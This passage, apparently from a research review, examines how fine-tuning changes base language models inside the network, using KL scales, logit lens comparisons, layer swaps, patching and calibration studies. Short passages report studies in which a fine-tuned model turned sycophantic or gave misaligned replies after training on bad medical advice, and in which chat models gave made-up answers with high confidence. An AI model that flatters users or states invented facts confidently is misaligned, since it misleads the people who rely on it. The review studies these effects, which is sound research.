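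This result is reassuring for one lightly tuned model from 2023, but it may not hold for models with several stages of post-training. The test also measured how well each lens recovered Vicuna's own output, which is a form of $C$, and did not compare Vicuna's decoded predictions with LLaMA's.

Both models also need exactly the same input tokens. If each generates its own answer, their inputs may differ from the second generated token onwards. Chat templates cause the same problem here as they do for CKA.

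### How large a difference is

Top-$k$ overlap, a common alternative to KL, measures how much the two models' lists of the $k$ most likely tokens have in common. It ignores how the probability is spread. Doubling the logits (2, 1, 0), as in the introduction, gives a KL of 0.116 nats from the doubled distribution to the original, but the overlap is perfect at every $k$. Overlap is therefore poorly suited to studying overconfidence. It can also fall when tokens near the cut-off swap places, even if their probabilities are tiny and KL barely changes.

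KL values have a unit, but it is hard to say whether 0.1 is a lot. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) provide some reference points in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*. They recorded the probability each model gave to each of 10,000 texts from the Pile, a public collection of training text, and estimated KL from how the models' log-probabilities differed across those texts.

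| Comparison | Median KL (bits per byte) |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model and its base model (66 pairs) | 0.40 |
| A model before and after 8-bit quantisation | 0.44 |
| A model before and after 4-bit quantisation | 0.49 |
| Two random models of the same type, such as Llama 3 | 0.95 |
| Two random models of any type | 2.2 |
| Neighbouring layers of one model, through the logit lens | 3.0 |

On this scale, a fine-tuned model is usually closer to its base model than to another model of the same type. If a token averages about four bytes, 0.40 bits per byte is roughly 1.1 nats per token.

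The value for fine-tuning is slightly below that for 8-bit quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely but usually reduces accuracy only a little. A value of 0.40 therefore need not mean a large change in behaviour. The estimate comes from general text, not conversations, and Kishino and colleagues did not test how much it would change in another domain.

The figure for neighbouring layers gives reason for caution about the logit lens, because moving by one layer within a model typically changes the decoded prediction several times as much as fine-tuning changes the output. The researchers note that predictions from the shallow layers are very noisy. Comparing the same layer in two closely related models should cancel some of this noise, but perhaps not all of it.

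### Which tokens differ

Most curves average over many tokens, but fine-tuning changes some predictions much more than others. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had Llama 2 7B Chat answer 1,000 queries, always choosing its most likely token. They then checked how the base model ranked each chosen token given the same preceding text. The base model ranked 77.7 per cent of them first and 92.2 per cent in its top three. Vicuna and Mistral Instruct, both trained with SFT, gave similar results.

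The tokens that ranked lower in the base model mostly concerned style and safety, such as "Thank", "However", "Remember" and the openings of refusals. Words carrying an answer's facts usually ranked first in both models. The KL divergence between the two models' outputs was highest at the start of an answer and fell as the answer went on. Lin and colleagues take these results as support for the superficial alignment hypothesis.

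The ranks do not show what the base model would have written unaided, because at every position it was given the chat model's previous words, and a beginning such as "Thank you for asking! The" indicates what kind of text to continue. The ranks also do not measure confidence, so fine-tuning could have made the chat model overconfident about the same factual words that seem unaffected.

*Sparse but Critical* extends the analysis to RLVR, using full probabilities instead of ranks. It compares Qwen2.5-32B with two models trained from it, on the trained models' answers to problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. One was trained with SimpleRL, a restrained form of GRPO, and the other with DAPO, which lets the probabilities of unlikely tokens rise further and has no penalty for moving away from the base model. JS divergence from the base model was close to zero at more than 98 per cent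 of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83 per cent for DAPO. An SFT model differed from the base at many more positions.

Divergence was again highest near the beginning of an answer, with a smaller rise near the end. SimpleRL mostly changed predictions that were already uncertain in the base model, while DAPO also changed some confident ones. Even where the models differed substantially, the trained model's most likely token was among the base model's top three more than 80 per cent of the time for DAPO and 90 per cent for SimpleRL.

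The few changed tokens had a large effect. The researchers let the base model write answers but took the next token from the SimpleRL model wherever the two diverged strongly. Replacing about 38 tokens per answer, or 3.9 per cent, raised accuracy from 8 per cent to over 25, matching the SimpleRL model's. In the reverse test, inserting about 29 base-model tokens per answer lowered the SimpleRL model's accuracy to the base model's level. Reproducing DAPO's larger gains took about 280 replacements per answer.

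These comparisons all use final outputs, but they affect how one should read a layerwise curve. If 2 per cent of tokens have a KL of 3 nats and the rest have none, the average is 0.06 nats, the same as if every token had a KL of 0.06. An average over a chat model's answers may also mainly reflect changes of style. One could study only the tokens on which the models disagree, but choosing tokens by their final disagreement guarantees that the curve ends high, so the divergence would appear to arise late partly because of how the tokens were chosen. Plotting separate curves for all tokens, factual answer tokens and the most divergent tokens would show how much the curve's shape depends on this choice.

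### Changes in early layers can appear late

There is little direct evidence on $D^{l}$, and the clearest same-layer comparison covers only reinforcement learning on mathematics. In *Not How Many, But Which*, Sehanobish and Lovering (2026) trained Qwen2.5 base models with GRPO and LoRA, which adds the product of two small matrices, $B$ and $A$, to each weight matrix. In some runs they froze $A$ and trained only 10,000 or 50,000 entries of $B$. They chose these entries before training, keeping those with the largest average gradient or average squared gradient over a few dozen examples.

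On GSM8K, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score rose from 9.5 per cent to 64.2 per cent with 10,000 selected entries, but only to 9.8 per cent with 10,000 random ones. With ordinary LoRA, it rose to 62.8 per cent. Between 70 and 98 per cent of the selected entries were in the first five layers.

The researchers then ran 100 mathematics problems through the original and trained models, decoded every layer with the logit lens and compared the top 25 tokens. The predictions changed most in the later layers, even though most of the trained entries were in the earliest ones. Comparing the predictions by KL divergence gave similar results, as did testing Llama models, which had already been instruction-trained. The next table compares the Qwen models' final outputs before and after training, both for entries chosen by squared gradient and for random entries. An overlap of 1 means the two lists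 of top tokens are identical.

| Base model | KL, selected | KL, random | Top-25 overlap, selected | Top-25 overlap, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.283 | 0.004 | 0.759 | 0.987 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.240 | 0.012 | 0.804 | 0.973 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.154 | 0.008 | 0.878 | 0.980 |

Training random entries changed the weights by a similar amount but barely changed the predictions, which is more evidence that the norm of an update is a poor guide to its effect.

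Fine-tuning can change an early layer without affecting the logit lens's predictions until much later. Suppose, ignoring normalisation, that the hidden state has two entries and the readout uses only the second, which equals the log of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no". After layer 3, the base model's state is (1, 0) and the fine-tuned model's is (1.5, 0). The logit lens gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 in both, so $D$ is 0. Layer 28, which is identical in the two models, adds twice the first entry to the second. The states become (1, 2) and (1.5, 3), which give "yes" probabilities of 0.88 and 0.95. The predictions therefore diverge at layer 28 because of weights that changed at or before layer 3.

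Sehanobish and Lovering also suggest that the updates compound with depth. Noise in early decoding may contribute too. If the logit lens returns much the same irrelevant tokens for both models in the early layers, the predictions will overlap heavily whatever the hidden states contain.

A smaller cluster of selected entries near the output could account for some of the late rise. The averages also cover only the prompts and problem statements, not the answers that reinforcement learning trained the models to write. Even so, the late rise is good evidence that fine-tuning can make its important changes well before the layers where predictions diverge.

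Hidden states can become more similar in later layers while the predictions decoded from them diverge. In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) gave three models sentences that used the same word with different meanings, such as the bank of a river and a bank that holds money. The hidden states for the two meanings were furthest apart in the middle layers and then drew closer again, while KL between the decoded predictions peaked in the final layers. The high final KL was partly a result of selection, because the researchers kept only pairs whose final predictions clearly differed. But swapping late hidden states between the two sentences did change the output. Each comparison was within one model, but a base model and its fine-tuned version could plausibly also have similar late states and different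 late predictions.

Late layers can also bring predictions closer together. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) compares ordinary prompts with strings that an algorithm optimised to have the same effect. Under the logit lens, the KL divergence between predictions for the two kinds of prompt dropped sharply in the last few layers of both base and instruction-tuned models. In the early layers, the divergence was larger in the base models.

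### Instruction-tuned models settle on a prediction later

For chat models, the most direct evidence concerns $C^{l}$. *The Convergence Gap* (Zhou, 2026) compared six base models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen3, Mistral, OLMo 2 and DeepSeek-V2 families with their instruction-tuned versions. The instruction-tuned models stayed further from their own final predictions until later in the network.

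A difference in the final outputs could produce such a gap by itself, as in the layer 20 example. Zhou therefore matched tokens on which the two models' final predictions had similar confidence, entropy (how spread out the probabilities are) and margin between the top two tokens. In the late layers, the instruction-tuned models were still further from their final predictions than the base models were from theirs, by 0.425 nats with the logit lens and 0.762 with the tuned lens. Their top token also changed slightly more often in the remaining layers, by about 0.2 changes per token. This count doesn't depend on distance to the final output.

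The gap appears to be real in these models, although its size depends heavily on the lens. It does not show at which layer each pair's predictions diverge, because Zhou reports no curve of $D^{l}$. Two models could make different predictions from the middle layers onwards while one of them settles later. Late settling is also different from uncertainty about the answer. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025) used the tuned lens on five models, including Llama 3 8B and its Instruct version. Wrong answers tended to go with later settling, but 80 per cent of the correlations were below 0.3.

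The gap also depends on the prompt format and on who wrote the text. In four of the families, Zhou had the instruction-tuned model write an answer and then ran both models over the same tokens. The late gap was 1.181 nats when the instruction-tuned model received its chat template and 0.549 when it did not, so the template accounted for more than half of the gap. With final predictions matched, the gaps fell to 0.548 and 0.202.

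Zhou then repeated the test on text that the base models had written. The gap was 0.610 nats with the template but 0.025 after matching, with an interval from −0.183 to 0.233. The matching was less exact in this test, so the result is weak evidence that the gap disappears. Still, it raises the possibility that instruction-tuned models settle late mainly when they read text in their own style. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, the similarity between hidden states also depended on which model had written the text.

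## Swapping layers and states between the two models

Comparing hidden states or decoded predictions can show that a base model and its fine-tuned version differ at some layer, but not that the difference began there or that it matters. The residual stream may have carried it from an earlier layer, and later layers may not use it.

Researchers test both points by building hybrids of the two models:

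- Layer swapping, also called model stitching, moves weights. A hybrid might take its first 8 layers from the base model and the other 24 from the fine-tuned one.
- Cross-model patching moves hidden states. One runs a donor model over a text and saves its states after a chosen layer. The other model then processes the same text with the donor's states in place of its own at that layer. Du and colleagues, for instance, used patching to study factual knowledge.

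Patching every token's state after layer 8 is equivalent to taking the first 8 layers from the donor, because the later layers receive no other input. Patching only some tokens is more selective. Both methods depend on the models' common ancestry, since a late layer can only use a state arranged roughly like those it normally receives.

A successful patch shows that a difference is present at a layer and affects the output. It doesn't show which layer produced the difference, because the patched state depends on all the layers below. *Weight Patching* (2026) likewise distinguishes where information takes effect from the weights that are its source. Finding the source requires comparing patches at successive layers or swapping small blocks of weights.

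### The four-cell test

Fine-tuning may change the late layers in a way that works on any input, or only on what the fine-tuned early layers supply. In *Same Targets, Different Computation*, Zhou separates these cases as follows:

1. Give both models the same plain prompt and let each pick its most likely next token. While they agree, add the token to the text and continue. Stop where they first disagree, and call the fine-tuned model's choice $t^+$ and the base model's choice $t^-$.
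2. Cut both models at the same layer, about 60 per cent of the way through. The layers below the cut produce an early state, $U_B$ in the base model and $U_F$ in the fine-tuned one. The layers above it form the late stack, $L_B$ or $L_F$.
3. Run the text through all four combinations of early state and late stack.
4. In each combination, measure the margin by which the logit of $t^+$ exceeds that of $t^-$:

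$$Y(U,L) = \mathrm{logit}_{U,L}(t^+) - \mathrm{logit}_{U,L}(t^-)$$

All four runs share the fine-tuned model's readout, so a change there can't account for differences between them. The effect of the fine-tuned late stack is the rise in the margin when it replaces the base model's late stack. Zhou measures this effect after each early state and subtracts to get the interaction $C$:

$$\Delta_B = Y(U_B, L_F) - Y(U_B, L_B), \qquad \Delta_F = Y(U_F, L_F) - Y(U_F, L_B), \qquad C = \Delta_F - \Delta_B$$

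The two-entry example from the logit lens comparison shows how the interaction arises. The first entry of the early state was 1 in the base model and 1.5 in the fine-tuned one, and a late layer added twice that entry to the margin between "yes" and "no". Suppose fine-tuning also changes the late layer so that it adds three times the entry.

| Early state | Margin with base late stack | Margin with fine-tuned late stack | Effect of late stack |
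|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 |

The interaction is 0.5. It would be 0 if the late change had added 1 to the margin regardless of the early state. A positive interaction can therefore arise when a late layer amplifies something that an early layer has strengthened, without any elaborate mechanism shared between early and late layers.

### Five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models

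Zhou ran the test on five model families with 600 prompts, half of them ordinary conversation and the rest about formatting and safety. Averaged over the families, the fine-tuned late stack added 0.759 logits to the margin after the base model's early state and 2.439 after the fine-tuned model's:

$$C = 2.439 - 0.759 = 1.680$$

| Model family | Interaction (logits) |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.253 |
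| Qwen2.5 32B | 1.302 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1.464 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.847 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.534 |

The late stack therefore kept only about 31 per cent of its effect when it received the base model's early state. An average gain of 0.759 logits corresponds to multiplying the odds of $t^+$ over $t^-$ by about 2.1, and a gain of 2.439 logits to multiplying them by about 11.5.

The interaction is $Y(U_F,L_F) - Y(U_F,L_B) - Y(U_B,L_F) + Y(U_B,L_B)$, which stays the same if the early and late layers swap roles. One could therefore equally say that the fine-tuned early layers have more effect when the fine-tuned late layers follow them.

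Zhou also checked which token ranked first in the whole vocabulary. Swapping in the fine-tuned late stack moved $t^+$ to first place in 22.3 per cent of cases when the early state came from the base model, and in 51.3 per cent when it came from the fine-tuned model. The complete fine-tuned model ranks $t^+$ first by definition. So in the other 48.7 per cent of cases, $t^+$ was already first when the fine-tuned early state went into the base model's late stack, which means the changes fine-tuning made before the cut were enough to put it there.

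The disagreements can also affect whether an answer is right. On GSM8K, Zhou found the first place where the models disagreed on a token with real content, forced one model's choice or the other's, and let the fine-tuned model finish the answer. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct solved 74.9 per cent of the problems with its own token and 71.7 per cent with the base model's. For the final Tülu 3 model, the figures were 80.9 and 78.4 per cent.

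### Seven descendants of one base model

Models derived from the same base model can have very different interactions. Zhou tested seven models derived from Llama 3.1 8B, cutting each at layer 19 of 32 and using the same 1,400 prompts.

| Fine-tuned model | Interaction (logits) |
|---|---|
| OpenMath2 | −0.535 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | 0.458 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama | 1.391 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 1.570 |
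| Hermes 3 | 1.646 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | 1.732 |
| Tülu 3 final | 2.202 |

OpenMath2 is a version fine-tuned on mathematics. On mathematics prompts, its late stack raised the margin by 3.430 logits after the base model's early state and by 3.275 after its own. The interaction of −0.154 was not distinguishable from zero, so the large effect of the late layers did not detectably depend on whether the early state came from a model that had received the mathematics fine-tuning. The fair comparison with Tülu 3's 2.202 is the −0.535 in the table, because both come from the same prompts.

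Further training does not always create an interaction. Zhou trained the base model further on either code or biomedical text, which improved its predictions in the chosen field by almost 5 per cent. The interactions on the common prompts were −0.002 and 0.018. But the biomedical model's interaction was 0.283 on biomedical prompts, so the result also depends on the prompts.

In Tülu 3, the interaction is smallest after SFT and grows most between the SFT and DPO checkpoints, although Chen and colleagues found that SFT changed the model's features most. The increase may not all be due to DPO, because each checkpoint is measured on the tokens where it disagrees with the base model, and those tokens differ between checkpoints.

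### The same answers learned in two ways

Released models differ in their data, training methods and much else, so Zhou ran a controlled experiment on Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each training problem appeared with four answer formats: plain text, JSON, XML and the answer written backwards. One version of the training specified the format with an ordinary instruction, while the other used an invented code such as "DAX", whose meaning the model had to learn.

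Both versions used the same 1,928 examples per run, the same target answers and the same LoRA settings. Every trained model produced the right format at least 99.8 per cent of the time on new problems. The table shows the interaction at the first token of the answer.

| Base model | Run | Ordinary instruction | Invented code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1 | 0.825 | 3.877 | 3.053 |
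| Qwen3-4B | 2 | 0.370 | 9.874 | 9.504 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3 | 1.577 | 5.712 | 4.134 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | −4.547 | −2.453 | 2.094 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | −6.220 | −2.499 | 3.721 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | −3.817 | 2.910 | 6.727 |

The invented code increased the interaction in all six runs, by an average of 5.564 logits in Qwen and 4.181 in Llama. Zhou suggests that the base model's early layers can already process a request for JSON, so a fine-tuned late stack can use their output. The base model's early layers can't interpret "DAX", so the late stack needs fine-tuned early layers to do that first.

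The sizes of the weight updates did not show this. Their norms were between 9.19 and 9.71 for all Qwen runs and between 10.68 and 10.84 for all Llama runs.

Five of the six Llama interactions are negative, so the late stack helped less when it followed the early state from its own model. Perhaps the fine-tuned early layers already favoured the right token, leaving less for the late layers to add. The experiment therefore supports a claim about the direction of the shift, but not about the sign of the interaction.

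Zhou also had to change the comparison token partway through, because the tokens originally chosen for the two versions matched in only 2 of 468 cases. A check using only the target token's logit still gave positive differences of 2.152 for Qwen and 4.129 for Llama. The interval for Qwen began at 0.060, so its effect on that measure is barely distinguishable from zero.

### How far to trust the hybrids

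A hybrid processes states that neither original model would produce, so its behaviour might reflect that mismatch rather than the effects of fine-tuning. Zhou's checks rule out some simple versions of this problem. Rotating one model's early states to align as closely as possible with the other's barely changed the average interaction, from 1.609 to 1.615 on held-out prompts. Using the base model's readout gave 1.704 instead of 1.680.

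The position of the cut affects the size of the interaction but not its sign:

| Where the late stack begins | Average interaction (logits) |
|---|---|
| 40% of depth | 1.667 |
| 50% | 1.795 |
| 60% | 1.692 |
| 70% | 1.418 |
| 80% | 1.146 |
| 90% | 0.843 |
| Last layer only | 0.340 |

All five families had a positive interaction at every cut. Even the last layer's change worked better when it received the fine-tuned model's state.

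A bigger limitation is that the test covers only the first position where the two models pick different tokens. At randomly chosen later disagreements, the interaction was 56 per cent as large. When Zhou scored the same pair of tokens at a position before the models disagreed, it was only 3 per cent as large. The 1.680-logit figure therefore applies to positions where the models disagree, and the average over all tokens would presumably be much lower.

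This selection leaves out some of the cases most relevant to overconfidence. If both models choose "Canberra" but one gives it a probability of 0.67 and the other 0.87, the test excludes that token. The main test also used prompts without a chat template, and the hybrids only predicted single tokens or scored short fixed continuations, so they never wrote complete answers.

Laubrock gives a clearer picture of how strangely hybrids can behave. Models judged whether German texts came from a human or an AI, and Laubrock scored how well their answers separated the two groups. A score of 0 is chance, and a negative score means that the model rated human texts as more AI-like. On textbook summaries, the open model Apertus 1.5 8B fell from 0.43 to −0.04 after SFT. Swapping layers gave these scores:

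| First 8 layers | Remaining 24 layers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 0.43 |
| Base | SFT | 0.59 |
| SFT | Base | −0.50 |
| SFT | SFT | −0.04 |

The first 8 layers determined whether the model did well. But the hybrid with SFT layers at the bottom scored far below both parent models, so the swap did more than transfer the changes SFT had made. In all, 6 of 18 Apertus hybrids and 4 of 18 OLMo 2 hybrids scored reliably above or below both parent models.

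Only 1 of 28 hybrids did so on a control task about whether factual statements were true. That is somewhat reassuring, but the models did well on the control task and were close to chance on the summaries, where a small disturbance can reorder the texts. On short chat messages, the early-layer result held in only one direction. Swapping the first 8 base layers into the SFT version of Apertus undid the effect of SFT, but swapping the first 8 SFT layers into the base model did not produce it.

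### A difference can move from token to token

Laubrock's work on negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", shows how much where a difference appears depends on which tokens one examines. The OLMo 2 7B base model judged these statements poorly, and SFT largely fixed this. Using layer swaps, Laubrock traced the improvement mainly to the weights of layers 9 to 16. Laubrock then patched the SFT model's states into the base model, one layer at a time, and measured what share of the improvement each patch reproduced.

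| Layer | Share transferred by the statement's tokens (%) | Share transferred by the tokens after it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22 | 36 |
| 12 | 82 | 37 |
| 14 | 67 | 52 |
| 16 | 33 | 97 |

From layer 20 onwards, patching the statement's tokens transferred none of the improvement, while patching only the last token of the prompt transferred most of it (89 per cent at layer 20). Attention had moved the difference from the statement to the words after it, and then to the position where the answer begins. A researcher who patched only the last token would have found little before layer 20 and might have concluded that the change happened in the later layers, although it came from weights in the first half of the network.

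The route differed between models. In Apertus, the tokens after the statement already transferred 96 per cent of the improvement at layer 10, while the statement's own tokens never transferred more than 23 per cent.

In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) tested the role of earlier tokens in a wider range of behaviours. They used LoRA to teach three instruction-tuned models 12 behaviours each, then had the original model answer using the fine-tuned model's KV cache. This cache stores the keys and values through which attention reads earlier tokens.

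Conventions such as always replying in German mostly transferred to the original model, while skills such as extracting records from text mostly did not. Dispositions such as sycophancy transferred to a substantial degree. For example, after training on bad medical advice, Qwen2.5-7B gave misaligned replies 7.2 per cent of the time. The original model never did so by itself, but it did 4.8 per cent of the time when it used the fine-tuned model's cache for both prompt and answer.

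Much of the effect came from a few tokens, especially in the system prompt and the chat template. Comparing hidden states only at the answer tokens could therefore show a large difference without showing that the model computed it while reading the prompt. The cache covers all layers at once, so the experiment can't show which layers produced the effect. The fine-tuned models seemed to rely less on their caches after training at a higher learning rate or with all weights unfrozen.

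### Equal weight changes with unequal effects

In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) compared the size of each layer's weight change with its effect on behaviour. They used reinforcement learning to train several versions of a 32-billion-parameter coding model from the same SFT checkpoint. A loose reward required programs to pass tests with small inputs, while a strict reward also required them to handle larger ones. On hard problems, models trained with stricter rewards wrote fewer programs that exceeded the time or memory limit but more that gave wrong answers.

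The researchers subtracted the weights of a model trained with a looser reward from those of a model trained with a stricter one. The squared difference was spread almost evenly across layers 2 to 63, with about 1.56 per cent of the total in each. Within each layer, the difference was also spread over many directions, and the ten strongest accounted for only 10 to 19 per cent of the variance.

They then swapped layers between the two models and counted how often programs exceeded the limits:

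| Layers, numbered from 0 | Share of the network | Effect of swapping them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 25% | Almost none |
| 16 to 47 | 50% | The full shift in behaviour, or slightly more |
| 24 to 31 | 12.5% | About half of the shift |
| 48 to 63 | 25% | Almost none |

The hybrids solved between 32.8 and 37.4 per cent of the problems, so the swaps did not simply break the model. This is strong evidence that a change can be spread across the weights while its effect comes mainly from the middle layers. However, the experiment compared two fine-tuned models rather than a base model and a model fine-tuned from it, and it tested one kind of behaviour on 123 hard problems. A comparison with the base model might well show a different pattern across layers.

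*Alignment is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) also points to the middle layers, though its experiment was much smaller, with only 80 pairs of answers. Chaudhury patched states from Llama 3.2 1B Instruct into its base model and measured how strongly it then favoured answers that people preferred. The effect was largest around layer 8 of 16. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, by contrast, swapping any block of layers barely affected OLMo 2 13B's accuracy on general knowledge.

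### Important layers that fine-tuning inherits

Li and colleagues, who found that the layers that change most are not necessarily the most important, fine-tuned four models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 2 7B, on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. To estimate importance, they used edge attribution patching, which scores the connections between a model's components:

1. Run the fine-tuned model on a normal prompt and on a copy with the key information masked.
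2. For each connection from component $u$ to component $v$, record how masking changes the signal that $v$ receives. Call this change $\Delta a_v$.
3. Calculate the gradient of the task score $\mathcal{L}$, which is the margin between the right answer and the best wrong one, with respect to that signal.
4. Multiply the two and average over prompts, which gives the estimated effect of disrupting the connection:

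$$S_{u \to v} = \bigl|\,\mathbb{E}\,\langle \nabla_{a_v}\mathcal{L},\ \Delta a_v\rangle\bigr|$$

The 400 highest-scoring connections preserved at least 90 per cent of each model's performance. Most of their importance was concentrated in a few layers, whereas changes in attention were spread more evenly across the network. Change and importance were also mismatched for hidden states. The scores are approximations, but disrupting the chosen connections reduced performance much more than disrupting the same number of randomly selected connections.

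This mismatch is understandable because the score measures how much the fine-tuned model's performance on the task depends on a connection, not how much fine-tuning's change to that connection affects performance. A layer may be essential for translation but have been just as essential before fine-tuning.

There is good evidence for such inheritance in mathematics. In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) disabled one layer at a time in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B by setting its weights to zero. They did this for four versions of each model: base, instruction-tuned, trained on a stronger model's answers, and trained with RLVR.

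Layer 23 in Qwen and layers 15 and 18 in Llama were critical in all four versions. Without them, accuracy on mathematics fell by 60 to 80 per cent. On trivia questions, removing a layer lowered accuracy by at most 10 to 30 per cent, except for the first few layers, which the models needed to write coherent text. With layer 23 disabled, the Qwen base model still wrote fluent solutions but made elementary errors, such as calculating 120 divided by 0.4 as 2,400.

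These results may help explain why OpenMath2's late stack worked so well on the base model's early state. Both of Llama's critical layers lie below Zhou's cut at layer 19, so the early state already includes their output. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. A layer could also stay critical even if fine-tuning changes what it computes. In addition, disabling a layer can hurt performance partly because the later layers receive an unfamiliar state.

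### Late expression with early dependence

These experiments make the choice between late and distributed divergence too simple. Two models' predictions may separate only in the last layers for quite different reasons, which the four-cell test can help to distinguish:

| Result of the four-cell test | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| $\Delta_B$ is large and $C$ is near zero | The change in the late layers works by itself |
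| $\Delta_B$ is small and $C$ is large | The late layers produce the difference, but only from a state that fine-tuned early layers have prepared |
| $\Delta_B$ and $\Delta_F$ are both small, although the outputs differ | The early layers made the change, and the base model's late layers express it almost as well |

OpenMath2 fits the first row on mathematics prompts. The instruction-tuned models fall mostly between the second and third. Their late layers had much more effect when given their own early states than when given the base model's, and those early states were often enough to produce the new token. For such models, a late rise in KL divergence would be weak evidence that fine-tuning changed only the output.

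The same reasoning applies to overconfidence. If it came entirely from the late layers, running the fine-tuned late layers on the base model's early state would produce as much overconfidence as the full fine-tuned model shows. If it depended on earlier layers, much of the extra confidence would disappear in that hybrid. Zhou's published results don't distinguish between these possibilities, but the same four runs could if they also covered tokens on which the models agree and recorded the probability of the chosen answer.

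## What happens to uncertainty inside the fine-tuned model

Fine-tuning could make a model overconfident in two ways. It could erase the information in the hidden states that separates answers likely to be right from answers likely to be wrong. Or it could leave that information in place and change how the model turns it into a probability. Layer-swap experiments have not shown which happens, because they measured margins between rival tokens, not confidence in an answer. Other researchers have looked for this information directly by fitting probes and other simple maps to the hidden states.

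### Calibration at the output

The claim that post-training harms calibration goes back at least to OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites that report for the finding that instruction tuning and RLHF worsen calibration even when accuracy improves.

Earlier studies had tested chat models only in their chat format, so the format itself might have caused their overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) separated the effect of the format from that of fine-tuning by running six fine-tuned models with and without the chat template on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. It treated the probability of each of the four options as a confidence, so the expected calibration error (ECE) below covers rejected options as well as chosen ones.

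| Model | Base | Fine-tuned, plain prompt | Fine-tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On this test, fine-tuning raised ECE by an average of 0.131, and the template added another 0.027, about a sixth of the total increase.

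The pattern also holds when models write their own answers. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested several model families on 22,267 factual questions. After fine-tuning, ECE rose from 0.018 to 0.262 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.017 to 0.264 in Mistral Nemo 12B. The base models made only 38 to 104 high-confidence errors each, while the fine-tuned models gave many invented answers a probability of 0.95 or more. On TriviaQA, Tan and colleagues found that OLMo 2 7B had an ECE of 0.163 after SFT, 0.196 after DPO and 0.212 after RLVR, so most of the miscalibration was already present after the first stage.

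There are exceptions. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, asked each TriviaQA question ten times and took the share of answers that agreed with the majority as the model's confidence. GLM-Z1-32B, which was trained with SFT on reasoning traces and then reinforcement learning, had an ECE of 0.120, against 0.146 for its base model. DeepMath-Zero, which went straight from Qwen2.5-7B to reinforcement learning, was worse calibrated than its base, with an ECE 0.042 higher. Two models trained only on other models' reasoning were also worse, by 0.015 and 0.073. These are single models, so the training recipe is only one possible reason for the difference. The size of the weight change is an unlikely explanation, because by the same study's measure GLM-Z1-32B's weights moved nearly 300 times as far as DeepMath-Zero's.

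Base models are well calibrated mainly in the probabilities they assign to answer tokens. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked the six base models to state a percentage for each MMLU option instead, the models' ECE ranged from 0.17 to 0.52, and the fine-tuned models did worse.

One experiment in that study bears on where the extra confidence comes from. The researchers showed each fine-tuned model a question with an answer and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The answer appeared either in the model's own turn or in the user's. The models were more confident in the same answers when those answers appeared in their own turn. The average difference was 16 percentage points when the researchers measured confidence by the probability the model assigned to "true", and 27 when the model chose from a verbal scale running from "very low" to "very high".

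The two versions have identical weights, including those of the readout, so the difference in confidence must reach the readout through the hidden states. At least this part of the overconfidence cannot come from a fixed rescaling of the logits at the end of the network.

### What a successful probe proves

Researchers usually look for uncertainty inside a model by training a probe on its hidden states. If the probe picks out the right answer when the model gives the wrong one, it doesn't necessarily follow that the information was there and the last step discarded it. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* gives a small counterexample to that inference.

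Let the correct answer $Z$ be 0 or 1 with equal chance, and let the last hidden state equal $Z$. The model's logits for the two answers are 0 and $Z-2$.

| Correct answer | Logits | Probability of answer 1 | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, −2 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 1 | 0, −1 | 0.27 | 0 |

The model always chooses 0, so it is wrong whenever the correct answer is 1. A probe on the hidden state gets all of those cases right. But the logits separate the two kinds of case (correct answer 0 and correct answer 1) just as well, since the probability of answer 1 is 0.27 in one and 0.12 in the other. The readout preserves this difference, which is lost only when the model chooses the more probable answer.

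In general, if $R$ is the last hidden state, $S$ the logits and $\hat Z$ the chosen answer, then

$$H(Z \mid R) \le H(Z \mid S) \le H(Z \mid \hat Z)$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty about $Z$ that remains for an ideal decoder. A probe that beats the chosen answer shows only that the two ends differ. To show that the readout discards information, one has to beat the best decoder of the logits. The study tried this on Pythia 1.4B, a small open base model, with a task in which the model had to recall which item the prompt had paired with a name. On 193 errors at the last checkpoint, a decoder of the hidden state had no detectable advantage over a decoder of the logits. The difference in log loss was −0.007, with an interval from −0.179 to 0.162.

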